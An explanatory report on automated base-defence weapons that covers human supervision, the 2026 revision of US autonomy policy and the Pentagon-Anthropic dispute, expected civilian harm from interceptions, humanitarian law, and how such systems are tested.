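The exception applies to attacks that leave little or no time for a human decision, yet it requires an operator who can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. One way to reconcile these conditions is to expect the operator to prevent repeated errors rather than the first one. If a gun fires a four-second burst at a friendly aircraft, the operator may be too late to stop it but can still switch the gun off before it fires at another. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one burst can do.

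Time is only part of the problem. To stop a mistaken shot, the operator must have information that shows the mistake, notice it, and act before the weapon fires. Suppose the screen shows the mistake in half of all cases, the operator notices it in 60 per cent of those, and then acts in time in 98 per cent. The chance of stopping the shot is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.29, or 29 per cent.

Even unlimited time would raise this only to 30 per cent. Better evidence, such as a camera image or a reliable list of the base's own drones, would help the operator much more.

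Real cases also suggest that the quality of information matters. The crew at Tower 22 dismissed two objects on their screens, and nobody had told the troops near Fort Hancock about the border agency's drone. Both cases show that people can make serious mistakes even when an object is slow enough to leave some time for thought, but neither shows what a supervisor would do with a fully automatic gun.

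People can also accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In laboratory experiments, people who monitor an automated system while doing other tasks tend to miss more of its failures if it has been consistently reliable. The same could happen at a base. If a system makes one false engagement in every 1,000 and a base has 50 engagements a year, its crews will see a false one about once in 20 years. Almost every operator will finish a deployment without seeing one, and will have learned from experience that the system is right.

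Trainers can counter this by putting simulated friendly aircraft and false tracks into exercises. The results also give a better estimate of how often operators intervene correctly than quiet shifts do. But an operator who knows that an exercise is under way may be more alert than one in the sixth hour of a night shift, so the measured rate is probably too high. The rate also depends on workload. If an operator has 30 seconds to assess one drone and ten arrive together, that leaves three seconds for each.

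More human checking can also leave a base less protected. An operator who hesitates over every unidentified track will prevent some false engagements but let some real attacks through. Testers need to count both false engagements and missed attacks, because a crew that never approved a shot would have no false engagements.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires the AI they adopt to be reliable, robust and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The revised directive could follow both instructions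 by shortening approvals and requiring better evidence about supervision, or it could only shorten approvals.

Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter to the Pentagon that month, he asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause accidents, and that the United States could lose access to bases abroad after an accident. The concern about access applies directly to forward bases, most of which are in other countries and depend on the host government's consent.

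Others want the rules to cover more software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that an autonomous weapon system should include any software that can select and engage targets through the weapons it directs. At a base, the directive would then cover the program that assigns drones to guns and interceptors, as well as the gun itself. This would help testing, because a fault in shared command software could affect every weapon connected to it. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would go further and extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In the Senate, Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

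It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance in November to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach initial operating capability by October 2027. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and at scale.

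### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Base defence also became an example in a dispute over who may limit the military's use of AI. The Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

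On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

Anthropic said that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. Pentagon officials said that they did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military use. The June order took the same position on control by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend.

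Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, offered a laser guarding sleeping soldiers as an example of an autonomous weapon that nobody could oppose. The example is persuasive partly because a laser fires no shells that could fall on a village, but it leaves open whether anyone is awake and watching the weapon. The laser could qualify for the exception that has existed since 2012 if an operator is watching it, but would need senior review under the 2023 text if everyone is asleep.

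The example also does little to settle the disagreement about reliability. A laser could select targets using fixed rules, a small trained classifier or a general-purpose AI model such as Claude, and the success of one is weak evidence about the others. Someone could therefore support the laser but object to a particular model controlling it, and a supplier's doubts about its own model are not an argument against every automatic base defence.

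### Whether base defence is the easy case

Michael's example reflects a general argument that automatic base defence avoids most of the objections to autonomous weapons. The argument depends on several premises, which hold better for mortar rounds than for drones.

The system is meant to fire at rockets, mortar rounds and drones, which carry no people. An object that follows a mortar round's path is nearly always uncrewed. Misidentifying a slower object can lead to an attack on people, as it did when three F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. Shells and debris can also hit people who were not targeted.

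A forward operating base is fixed, so planners can study the ground and set no-fire sectors in advance, which is harder for a weapon that moves around a battlefield. But the aircraft overhead change by the minute, and a new camp or market may appear outside the fence after planners have set the sectors. A gun's shells also travel well beyond the base, so they can endanger people outside it.

A person is often too slow to approve fire against a mortar round detected late, but usually not against a single drone when the crew has half a minute to respond. The case for automating fire against drones therefore has to rest on their number. A base could keep human approval for single drones and allow automatic fire only during a mass attack. But someone would have to decide when to switch, possibly in the first confused seconds of the attack, and switching would remove human approval just when friendly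 aircraft may be taking off to escape or fight.

Some people will die if the system does not fire, but the benefit of automatic fire is only the additional attacks it stops, and commanders have to weigh that against its additional mistakes. Suppose automatic fire raises the chance of stopping an attack from 60 to 75 per cent, and each attack that gets through kills 0.1 people on average. It then saves 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 lives per attack. If each false engagement kills one person on average, automatic fire saves more lives than it takes only if it adds fewer than one false engagement per 67 attacks.

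How demanding that limit is depends on the base. The table assumes 1,000 harmless tracks a day.

| Frequency of attacks | Harmless tracks per attack | Highest acceptable rate of false engagements |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 1,000 | 1 in 67,000 harmless tracks |
| One every 100 days | 100,000 | 1 in 6.7 million harmless tracks |

The same system could therefore save lives at a base under daily attack but cause more deaths than it prevents at a quiet one. The calculation gives every death equal weight, which some people would reject. Soldiers at a base have accepted some risk and have shelters and alarms, while a family in the next village may have neither. A commander who gives civilian harm more weight would need a lower rate of false engagements.

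Some critics also object on moral grounds that a person should make each decision to use force, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. This objection is weakest against a weapon that destroys mortar rounds in flight, and it becomes stronger as the chance rises that someone is inside the target or beneath it.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, including some automatic defences, it recommends effective human supervision and limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. It also recommends restricting these weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

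A C-RAM gun in an empty desert could meet those conditions fairly easily. The gun at the Baghdad embassy would have difficulty meeting the last one because it fires over a city. The Red Cross position therefore distinguishes between these two uses, while the US directive's exception treats them alike because it includes no test of how many civilians live nearby.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set a 2026 target for a binding agreement prohibiting fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reported in July that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because governments disagreed about definitions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international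 forums had not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

Whether a rule permits autonomous base defence depends largely on what it counts as human control. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and told the UN in 2016 that the right level varies with the situation. On that view, an officer who sets the gun's boundaries weeks before an attack may have exercised enough judgement over every shot it fires. A treaty requiring meaningful human control could allow or forbid this practice, depending on whether governments took the phrase to mean a human decision about each target.

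## How an interception can harm bystanders and friendly forces

Stopping an incoming weapon puts shells, wreckage or energy into the air above the people who live and work around the base. The Army has always used the LPWS gun in places where friendly people surround it, mostly soldiers, contractors and diplomats, as The War Zone points out. Beyond them are the neighbours. An interception can hurt either group in seven main ways:

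- The system fires at the wrong object, such as a friendly or civilian aircraft, and hits it.
- A shell misses, fails to self-destruct and lands live. It may explode on landing or lie there until somebody picks it up. A guided missile can also go astray, with a much larger warhead.
- A shell self-destructs as designed, and its fragments fall.
- The gun hits a mortar round, rocket or drone without setting off the warhead, which lands somewhere else and explodes there.
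- Wreckage from a drone falls, sometimes with burning fuel.
- A laser beam passes its target, or reflects off it, and reaches an aircraft or somebody's eyes.
- A jammer or microwave weapon disrupts other equipment, such as satellite navigation or the control link of a friendly drone.

### Fragments, wreckage and stray energy

A falling object speeds up until air resistance balances its weight. Its speed is then

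v = √(2mg ÷ (ρCA))

Here m is the object's mass, g is gravity, ρ is the air density, C is a drag coefficient and A is the area facing the airflow. The table gives results for compact lumps of steel after a long fall, with C = 1.

| Falling piece | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g shell fragment | 21 m/s | 0.2 joules |
| 30 g piece of a shell's base | 37 m/s | 20 joules |
| 5 kg drone part | 86 m/s | 18,000 joules |

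US military explosives-safety rules treat a fragment as hazardous if it has about 79 joules of energy or more. The smallest piece has far less than that, though it could still injure an eye, and the drone part has more than 200 times the threshold energy.

StrategyPage's *Phalanx Marches Through Afghanistan* (2012) claims that fragments from C-RAM shells are "generally too small to injure anyone" by the time they land. The article gives no source for this and wrongly says the shells explode near the target. According to Bulletpicker's *US Cartridge, 20mm MP-T SD, M940*, the M940 shell has no fuze that could make it do so. The claim about injuries is still plausible for small fragments from a high burst, because air slows a 1 g fragment from 1,000 m/s to roughly its terminal velocity within about 170 m. It is less convincing for heavier fragments and for shells that burst close to the ground.

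Wreckage also keeps moving forward as it falls. If a gun hits a drone flying at 50 m/s at a height of 500 m, dense parts take about ten seconds to reach the ground and can land up to 500 m further forward. The engine of a drone destroyed over an empty field may therefore hit a house.

A laser beam can be dangerous to the eyes far beyond its target. A 20 kW beam that spreads by 50 microradians is 1 m across after 20 km. At that width it can barely damage a drone, but its intensity is still about 500 times a common eye-safety limit for ten seconds of exposure to near-infrared light.

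The risk from radio countermeasures depends on what is nearby. DefenseScoop reports that some US bases are close to large cities and airports, where counter-drone equipment raises concerns about civilian safety. A jammer that is harmless at a desert outpost could interfere with an airliner's navigation near an airport.

### Calculating the expected harm

To compare these dangers, a planner can estimate how many people each one hurts in an average engagement:

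expected harm = chance that it happens × people exposed × chance that an exposed person is hurt

The total expected harm is the sum over all seven. Suppose 2 per cent of engagements send a live mortar warhead outside the fence, where it endangers everyone within 30 m. In a town with 1,000 people per square kilometre, a circle of that radius contains 2.8 people on average. If the explosion injures one in five of them, the expected number of injuries is 0.02 × 2.8 × 0.2 = 0.011 per engagement, or about one in every 90 engagements.

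For the gun's own shells, the first term becomes the average number that land live. If 1 per cent of a 300-shell burst fails to self-destruct, three shells land live. Suppose each one endangers people within about 4 m, an area of 50 m², and hurts one in five of them, since walls and roofs protect many. In the same town, an average of 0.05 people are in that area, so the burst hurts 3 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.03 people on average. This figure rises in proportion to the number of people living under the line of fire.

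| Where the shells land | People per km² | People hurt per burst | Bursts per injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert with a few farms | 10 | 0.0003 | 3,300 |
| Scattered villages | 100 | 0.003 | 330 |
| Town | 1,000 | 0.03 | 33 |
| Dense city | 10,000 | 0.3 | 3 |

The 1 per cent is an assumption. General Dynamics advertises "demonstrated reliability of function at range" for the M940, which may refer only to shells exploding on impact. Neither the company nor the Army appears to have published a failure rate for the self-destruct feature, or the size of the danger area around the gun. Army units report duds by production lot for other ammunition, so figures for this shell probably exist.

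Combat experience offers a rough check on the model. The platoon sergeant Yarbrough quoted knew of no civilian casualties in nearly 200 engagements in Iraq. If every engagement had sent 300 shells over a town, the model would predict six injuries in all, with about a 1 in 400 chance of none. Over scattered villages it would predict 0.6, and none would be the most likely result. If the sergeant's count is right, either the true failure rate was well below 1 per cent or most of the shells landed where few people lived. Injuries may also have gone unrecorded.

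A few bursts can be much worse than the average. Because the self-destruct charge depends on the tracer, one badly made lot of tracers could cause many failures together. If one lot in ten has a 10 per cent failure rate and the others never fail, the overall rate is still 1 per cent, but most bursts leave no live shells and a burst from a bad lot leaves 30.

Shells with no defect can also land live if the gun fires at a low angle. If a gun fires a 300-shell burst at a low drone and a tenth of the shells reach the ground before their tracers burn out, 30 land live. Over a town, this raises the expected number of people harmed per burst from 0.03 to 0.3.

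### Who bears the risk

These figures should be weighed against the harm from not firing. On 10 March 2026, defenders shot down five of six drones launched at a US diplomatic compound beside Baghdad airport, and the sixth hit near a guard tower. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, estimates that zero to three people were injured. According to one report, three guards went to hospital, but a US official said no one was injured.

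Suppose a mortar round that reaches the base hurts 0.2 people on average, and the gun stops 75 per cent of the rounds it engages. The table shows the number of people hurt per incoming round. Live shells are the only danger outside the fence that it includes.

| Choice | On the base | Outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fire over villages | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.053 |
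| Fire over a town | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Fire over a dense city | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Firing over the town cuts the total harm by 60 per cent, but its residents, who were in no danger from a round heading for the base, bear more than a third of the harm that remains. Firing does more harm than good if the town has more than about 5,000 people per square kilometre, or about 3,600 if the planner also counts the live warheads that land outside the base.

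People living near the base also benefit if the gun stops rounds that would have hit them, like the rockets that killed a child in Baghdad in November 2020. If the gun protects only the base, it exposes them to its shells without defending them from such rockets.

When an army defends a city, the same people are at risk from the attack and from the interception. *How Russia weaponized the trolley problem against Ukraine's air defenses*, an article from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet that openly takes Ukraine's side, describes operators with seconds to judge whether a missile is heading for a city, a field or a school. Even if they stop it, burning debris may fall on homes. A resident of Kyiv might reasonably accept that danger in exchange for protection, but a villager living beside a foreign base has less reason to.

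A defence may also change how often attacks happen. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg, in an article on Israel's Iron Dome, argue that the law should encourage such systems, but found evidence that deploying them can lead to more rocket fire. In the town example, firing at each incoming round reduces its harm from 0.20 to 0.08, so an attacker who responded with two and a half times as many rounds would cancel the benefit.

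### Documented cases

The war with Iran showed that debris from interceptions can kill. On 17 March 2026, debris killed a 47-year-old Pakistani man in Abu Dhabi after air defences intercepted a ballistic missile. Airwars recorded the death and the local authorities confirmed it. In June, debris from intercepted drones injured a child and set vehicles on fire in Bahrain, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intercepted Iranian drone debris injures child in Bahrain*. Debris from an intercepted drone launched by Yemen's Houthi rebels killed one person and injured two in western Saudi Arabia, according to Associated Press' *Saudi civil defense says falling debris from intercepted Houthi drone kills 1* (2026). On 26 November, falling shrapnel hurt at least four people in Kuwait, according to Webindia123's *Kuwait says it intercepted Iranian drones targeting vital facility* (2026).

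National air defences probably made most of these interceptions, rather than guns at forward bases, and some of the targets were much larger than a mortar round. The cases also don't establish how often interceptions cause harm. Human Rights Watch's *Iran unlawful strikes across Gulf endanger civilians* (2026) reports at least 11 civilian deaths in the Gulf states by 16 March, some from falling debris. Iran had launched thousands of drones and missiles by then, so even if debris caused all 11 deaths, that would be fewer than one death for every 100 weapons launched.

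The evidence on C-RAM itself comes mainly from Baghdad. On 20 December 2020, attackers fired rockets at the US embassy. According to DW's *Rockets fired at US embassy in Baghdad* (2020), anonymous Iraqi security officials said the C-RAM gun had shot the rockets down, with minor damage to a residential complex and parked cars but no reported casualties. The embassy confirmed only that its defences had engaged. The officials did not say whether the damage came from rocket wreckage, the gun's shells or a rocket that got through.

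The injuries in Baghdad's Al-Shaljiya district, near the Green Zone, on 30 March 2026 are even harder to attribute because accounts differ on who fired and what fell. Airwars (2026) found that at least two people were hurt and three cars damaged. In late May, local media reported the same number of injuries and damaged cars in the same district. Those reports may describe a second incident or repeat the first, so adding the figures together could count the same injuries and damage twice.

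Researchers have investigated far more closely an explosion that injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes on the Bahraini island of Sitra before dawn on 9 March 2026. US Central Command blamed an Iranian drone and called reports of a failed Patriot missile a "LIE". Twelve days later, Bahrain's government said that a Patriot had been involved in intercepting a drone (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026, *Bahrain cites Patriot interception March 9 Iranian drone incident*).

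Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, concluded that the explosion of a US-operated Patriot missile had probably caused most of the damage. A video shows the missile about 240 m up as it disappears behind a building, and a flash 1.3 seconds later. The damage covered several streets and there was no crater, which suggests an explosion in the air, whereas Iran's Shahed drones usually explode on impact. Fragments also struck a house 120 m further along the missile's path.

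Lewis and colleagues consider four explanations:

- The missile malfunctioned.
- It hit a drone flying low over the houses.
- It chased a false radar return.
- It missed, and the drone exploded by itself.

They favour a malfunction, partly because no drone debris has appeared. This is weak evidence, because Airwars notes that no public images of missile fragments have appeared either. The size of the blast does little to show which warhead exploded, since the Patriot's probably held about 50 kg of explosive and a Shahed's whole warhead weighs about the same. The pattern of damage is stronger evidence that the missile exploded over the houses, but it fits a successful interception as well as a malfunction.

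Damage from defensive fire is hard to tell from damage from the attack because both weapons explode over the same streets within seconds of each other and both scatter metal. Each side also has a reason to blame the other's weapon. Investigators can learn more from the fragments if they reach them before anyone clears the street. The defenders' radar and firing records would help even more, because they show when and in what direction a weapon fired, but armies rarely publish them.

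### What the law requires

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that the protocol's definition of an attack covers violence against an adversary in defence as well as in offence. Troops who shoot at an incoming drone to defend a base may therefore have many of the same duties as an army that bombs a target.

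It is less certain whether every interception counts. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014) points out that the treaty's rules on protecting civilians cover attacks on targets on land but leave the rules for combat in the air largely as they were. A drone in flight is not on land, but the same article of the treaty also covers any warfare that may affect civilians on land, which includes shells falling on a village. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, so their obligations here depend on customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice.

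Distinction, the first of the three principles that matter most, means that a force may attack only military targets. A mortar round or attack drone plainly qualifies, unlike an airliner. The difficult cases arise when the crew is unsure. The legal question is then whether the crew did everything feasible to check, so an honest mistake is not automatically a violation.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Commanders must judge this on what they expect beforehand, so a good outcome does not excuse a shot that was expected to cause excessive harm. In the example of the town, they would weigh 0.03 civilian injuries per burst against 0.15 injuries prevented on the base, along with any fuel or aircraft saved. The law has no formula for comparing these. A shot can do more harm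 than good overall and still be lawful, because "excessive" does not simply mean "greater". The test also does not protect friendly soldiers under the line of fire, who depend on the army's own safety rules.

The third principle, precautions, gives the force at a base two duties. When it fires, it must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. Because it may also be attacked, it must protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, a duty that ICRC (2020) lists under Article 58 of the treaty. This includes not putting military sites in or near densely populated areas where feasible. A gun defending an embassy in the middle of Baghdad is difficult to reconcile with this duty, although an embassy cannot easily move.

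A gun that knocks a warhead off course also changes who is in danger. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021), an article in a Red Cross law journal, argues that deliberately sending a missile back towards the enemy is an attack. If the defender instead diverts it towards people under its own control, human rights law is also relevant, and dangerous debris may trigger a state's duty to protect life from foreseeable threats. The comparison is imperfect because a gun crew does not choose where a damaged warhead lands, but the crew can often foresee that some will land outside the base.

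### Estimating harm before an attack

Planners have to work out who lives under the line of fire when they set the no-fire sectors, because a crew cannot do this during an attack. For each direction and height of fire, planners can calculate where live shells, fragments and wreckage would land. With a map of where people are at different times of day, they can apply the expected-harm formula to each sector and compare the result with the harm that firing would prevent. For example, they might close a sector above a market in the morning and open it at night.

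Because the failure rate is uncertain, planners should try several values. In the town, a rate of 0.1 per cent gives 0.003 injuries per burst and a rate of 3 per cent gives 0.09. Firing prevents more harm than it causes at both rates, so the decision to fire does not depend on the exact figure. In the dense city, the same rates give 0.03 and 0.9 injuries per burst, while firing prevents 0.15, so planners need to know the true rate before they can decide.

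Moving the gun to the other side of the base can also reduce the harm, even if the failure rate is unknown. The gun then fires over villages instead of the town, so live shells hurt a tenth as many people at any failure rate.

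## How these systems are tested before and after fielding

To estimate how much harm an interception could do, planners need to know how many shells fail to self-destruct, where wreckage falls and how often the software picks the wrong object. Testers gather this evidence in stages, from single parts to the whole system in daily use. The table lists these stages in their usual order, although programmes often overlap or skip some.

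| Stage | What goes in | What testers measure | What a pass means | Harm it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component tests | Single shells, fuzes, lasers, jammers | Failure rates, fragments, stray energy | The part meets its specification | Live shells, dangerous fragments, interference |
| Simulation | Models of weapon, targets and weather | Thousands of virtual engagements | The design should work if the models are right | Any that the models include |
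| Real hardware, simulated targets | Artificial tracks | Decisions, timing, faults | The software handles those tracks correctly | Firing at the wrong object |
| Tracking without firing | Real aircraft, birds and drones | What the system would have fired at | It made few or no wrong choices in that traffic | Firing at the wrong object |
| Live fire | Real ammunition, practice targets | Hits, misses, where things land | The weapon can stop those targets | Live shells, displaced warheads, wreckage |
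| Weapon safety review | Earlier results, a list of hazards | Nothing new | An official accepts the remaining risk | Hazards that testers overlooked |
| Legal review | Intended use, accuracy data | Nothing new | The weapon is lawful for its intended use | Uses that would be indiscriminate |
| Trials with ordinary crews | Soldiers, realistic attacks | Success, errors, workload | A typical unit can use the system | Mistakes by operators |
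| Monitoring in service | Real attacks | Engagements and faults | No serious problem has appeared so far | Any, if someone looks for it |

In the US Army, the manufacturer and the programme office run most of the early tests, and the Army Test and Evaluation Command provides an independent check. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, approves test plans for the programmes it oversees and reports the results to Congress.

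### Parts, models and simulated targets

Testers can study the self-destruct feature without a target by firing shells from several production lots, including some that are hot, cold or old, and counting those that fail to explode in the air. They can measure fragments by exploding single shells inside a ring of panels that catch the pieces. DOT&E reported that in January 2025 the US Navy tested small-scale warheads for a long-range missile to learn how air slows their fragments. Similar data for the LPWS shell would show how fast its fragments are moving when they land. But parts that pass separate tests can still cause harm together, for example when a gun fires working shells at too low an angle.

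In a simulation, testers can put an airliner behind the target a thousand times without endangering anyone, but they first have to show that the models are good enough. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, and validation compares its predictions with measurements. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulation is suitable for a particular purpose. If a model predicts that shells pass 0.8 m from the target on average, but the true figure is 1.2 m, it would overestimate how often the gun hits. It might still predict well enough which field the shells land in.

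Engineers then feed tracks from a simulated attack to the system's real computers. They can check, for example, whether an inhibit blocks the shot in time when a simulated helicopter crosses the line of fire.

IFPC Inc 2 is a launcher that fires missiles at drones and cruise missiles to protect fixed sites. Army soldiers tried a prototype at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico from July to November 2024. According to DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)*, the simulation of the missile's flight was not accredited and failed to produce a flight in most engagements. DOT&E did not use the simulation results, which left only two live missile tests as evidence of effectiveness. The testers had also cancelled a live test against several targets at once.

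DOT&E concluded that soldiers could defeat some of the intended threats and that the Army needed more live testing. The Army nevertheless sent prototypes to South Korea in fiscal year 2025. It also planned to begin shipping the system to Guam between October and December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Indirect Fire Protection Capability System*. A full-production decision is not due until early 2027.

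DOT&E also rejected the accreditation of a simulation for a new Army air-defence radar, so it made no finding on how well the radar would deal with ballistic missiles. These two cases are good evidence that an independent office can stop weak data from counting as a pass, but they also show that little evidence of a system's performance may remain when it does.

### Tracking without firing

In the next stage, the radar and software monitor real airspace as normal, but the weapon cannot fire, and testers record every object the system would have engaged. This is the safest way to look for false engagements, because airliners, birds and friendly drones can all be present. At 1,000 harmless tracks a day, a month of recording covers 30,000, far more than a live-fire trial could include.

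Testers need an independent record of what each object was. Friendly aircraft can carry position loggers, and cameras can identify some birds. Without this record, testers may not be able to tell a mistake from a correct decision about an unknown drone.

A briefing by Raytheon, the maker of the Phalanx, lists mortar rounds, artillery shells, jets and helicopters among the objects used to test the gun. One picture is labelled "Track Only", which presumably means that the gun tracked any crewed aircraft without firing. The briefing does not state the number of passes or how often the software wrongly recommended firing.

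This stage cannot show where shells would land. It also provides weak evidence of how a crew would behave, because operators know that a mistake will not hurt anyone.

### How testers build a live-fire trial

Testers first choose the conditions to vary, such as the target's speed, its direction and the number of targets. Design of experiments is a statistical method for learning as much as possible from a limited number of engagements. Suppose testers have 32 engagements and want to study three conditions, each with two settings. If they run all eight combinations four times, each comparison between two settings uses all 32 engagements, 16 at each setting. If they instead ran eight engagements under standard conditions and eight with each condition changed on its own, each comparison would use only 16.

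The targets are surrogates, which imitate enemy weapons. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for surrogates that match the size, number and capability of real threats. Everstine's *U.S. Army Counter UAS Demo Aims To Replicate Current Threats* reports that an Army-led office used targets based on real threats in its sixth counter-drone demonstration, in April 2025. A surrogate that suits one purpose can be unsuitable for another. Testers can use an inert mortar round to check whether the gun hits, but not whether a hit would set off a live warhead or send it into a village.

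Range radars, high-speed cameras and position loggers record where the target and shells went. Testers should not rely on the system's own radar for this, because an error in its track could both cause a miss and make it look like a hit.

Before the trial, safety staff work out how far shells and wreckage could travel if something goes wrong. They clear that ground, close the airspace above it and give an officer the authority to stop the firing.

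Testers also need to write the scoring rules in advance. Suppose they launch 20 targets. Two break down by themselves, an inhibit blocks firing at three, and the gun stops 12 and misses three. The success rate is 60% if all 20 targets count, but 80% if only the 15 that the gun fired at count.

| Targets counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Those the gun fired at | 12 of 15, or 80% |
| All working targets | 12 of 18, or 67% |
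| All targets launched | 12 of 20, or 60% |

The first figure measures how well the gun shoots, and the second is closer to the protection people on the base would get. Testers who choose the scoring rule after seeing the results can make the same system look better or worse. They also need to score safety separately, by including some harmless objects in the trial and penalising the system for engaging them.

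Public results rarely include enough detail for this kind of analysis. The C-RAM programme held another demonstration at Yuma in September 2006, but the Pentagon test office's entry *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)* does not list the number of targets or hits. *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (Sherman, 2025) reports that soldiers using the Army's new air-defence command software intercepted two manoeuvring cruise missiles in an operational test in October 2025.

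Some systems enter base-defence trials with even less evidence. The makers of a rocket-armed resupply drone had reported only one engagement of an airborne target when the Army scheduled the drone for such trials in 2026, according to *Industry partners test drone-mounted rocket launcher at Fort Rucker* (Herlick, 2026).

### Why a range has no bystanders

Range safety rules remove the people whose safety is in question. If nobody lives under the line of fire, a trial without injuries is evidence that the range staff did their job, not that the gun would be safe beside a town. Testers therefore have to calculate most collateral damage:

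1. They record the paths of the shells and of the damaged target.
2. They count the shells that fail to self-destruct and search the ground for live shells and wreckage.
3. They use fragment measurements from component tests to calculate where the pieces would fall in different winds.
4. They turn the pattern to match the direction of fire at a real base and lay it over a map of where people live.
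5. They estimate how many people it would hurt, allowing for walls and roofs.

Suppose a trial fires 20 bursts of 300 shells, and 24 of the 6,000 shells land live. That is 0.4 per cent, or 1.2 live shells per burst. In the earlier example of firing over a town, each live shell injures 0.01 people on average, so the estimate is 0.012 injuries per burst, or about one injury every 83 bursts.

Testers count the live shells, but they largely assume how many people are outdoors and how likely those people are to be injured. They can check some of these assumptions by placing panels or dummies where they expect fragments to land, though a shell that hits soft sand may behave differently from one that hits a concrete roof.

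Live-fire trials also can't show whether the gun would hold its fire near an airliner, because no airliner is allowed nearby. DOT&E wants better tools for inserting virtual threats into live tests, and testers could use the same method to insert a virtual airliner.

DOT&E says that test ranges for lasers need special safety equipment, as well as sensors throughout the engagement zone to measure reflected light. The Federal Aviation Administration joined the military in a laser safety test at White Sands in March 2026.

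### Safety and legal reviews

In a weapon safety review, engineers list the possible hazards and rate each one's severity and likelihood. Under the Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, an accident that could kill someone is "catastrophic". If engineers also judge it "remote", meaning unlikely but possible during the system's life, the overall risk is "serious". They try to reduce the risk, for example with an inhibit or a larger no-fire sector, and an official must accept any remaining risk.

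The review can reveal a hazard that testers overlooked, but it produces no new measurements. If nobody has measured how often shells fail to self-destruct, the rating depends on judgement.

Each C-RAM modification needed a report on capabilities and limitations. This may be more useful to a commander than a simple pass, because it can describe the conditions in which the evidence does not apply.

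Lawyers separately examine whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a military target. A weapon that passes has at least one lawful use, but individual shots may still be unlawful, so a commander has to judge the expected harm at a particular base.

### Trials with ordinary crews

In an operational test, ordinary crews run the equipment under realistic conditions, because the soldiers who will use a system usually don't know its quirks as well as the engineers who built it. Testers record the crews' errors and reaction times and ask them about workload, fatigue and frustration. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration.

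These trials can reveal problems unrelated to aiming. In the IFPC trial, soldiers had frequent communications faults. They also completed only 22 of 52 planned reloads, because the reloading vehicles' cranes leaked hydraulic fluid. A launcher that cannot be reloaded stops protecting the base once it has fired all its missiles, however accurate they are.

An urgent deployment can displace this kind of testing. In February 2024 the Army sent four prototype vehicles, each with a 50-kilowatt laser, overseas. According to DOT&E's *Directed Energy Maneuver-Short Range Air Defense (DE M-SHORAD)*, the deployment kept planned scientific and technical testing from starting. The Army Test and Evaluation Command held a three-day assessment overseas that June, but DOT&E judged the data inadequate even for an early evaluation.

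DOT&E began overseeing the programme only in March 2024, after the Army had sent the vehicles abroad. It dropped its planned report because the Army was no longer pursuing the system, according to DOT&E's later entry on the laser. Soldiers had used the new weapon there, but the public still has no independent assessment of how well it worked or what dangers it posed.

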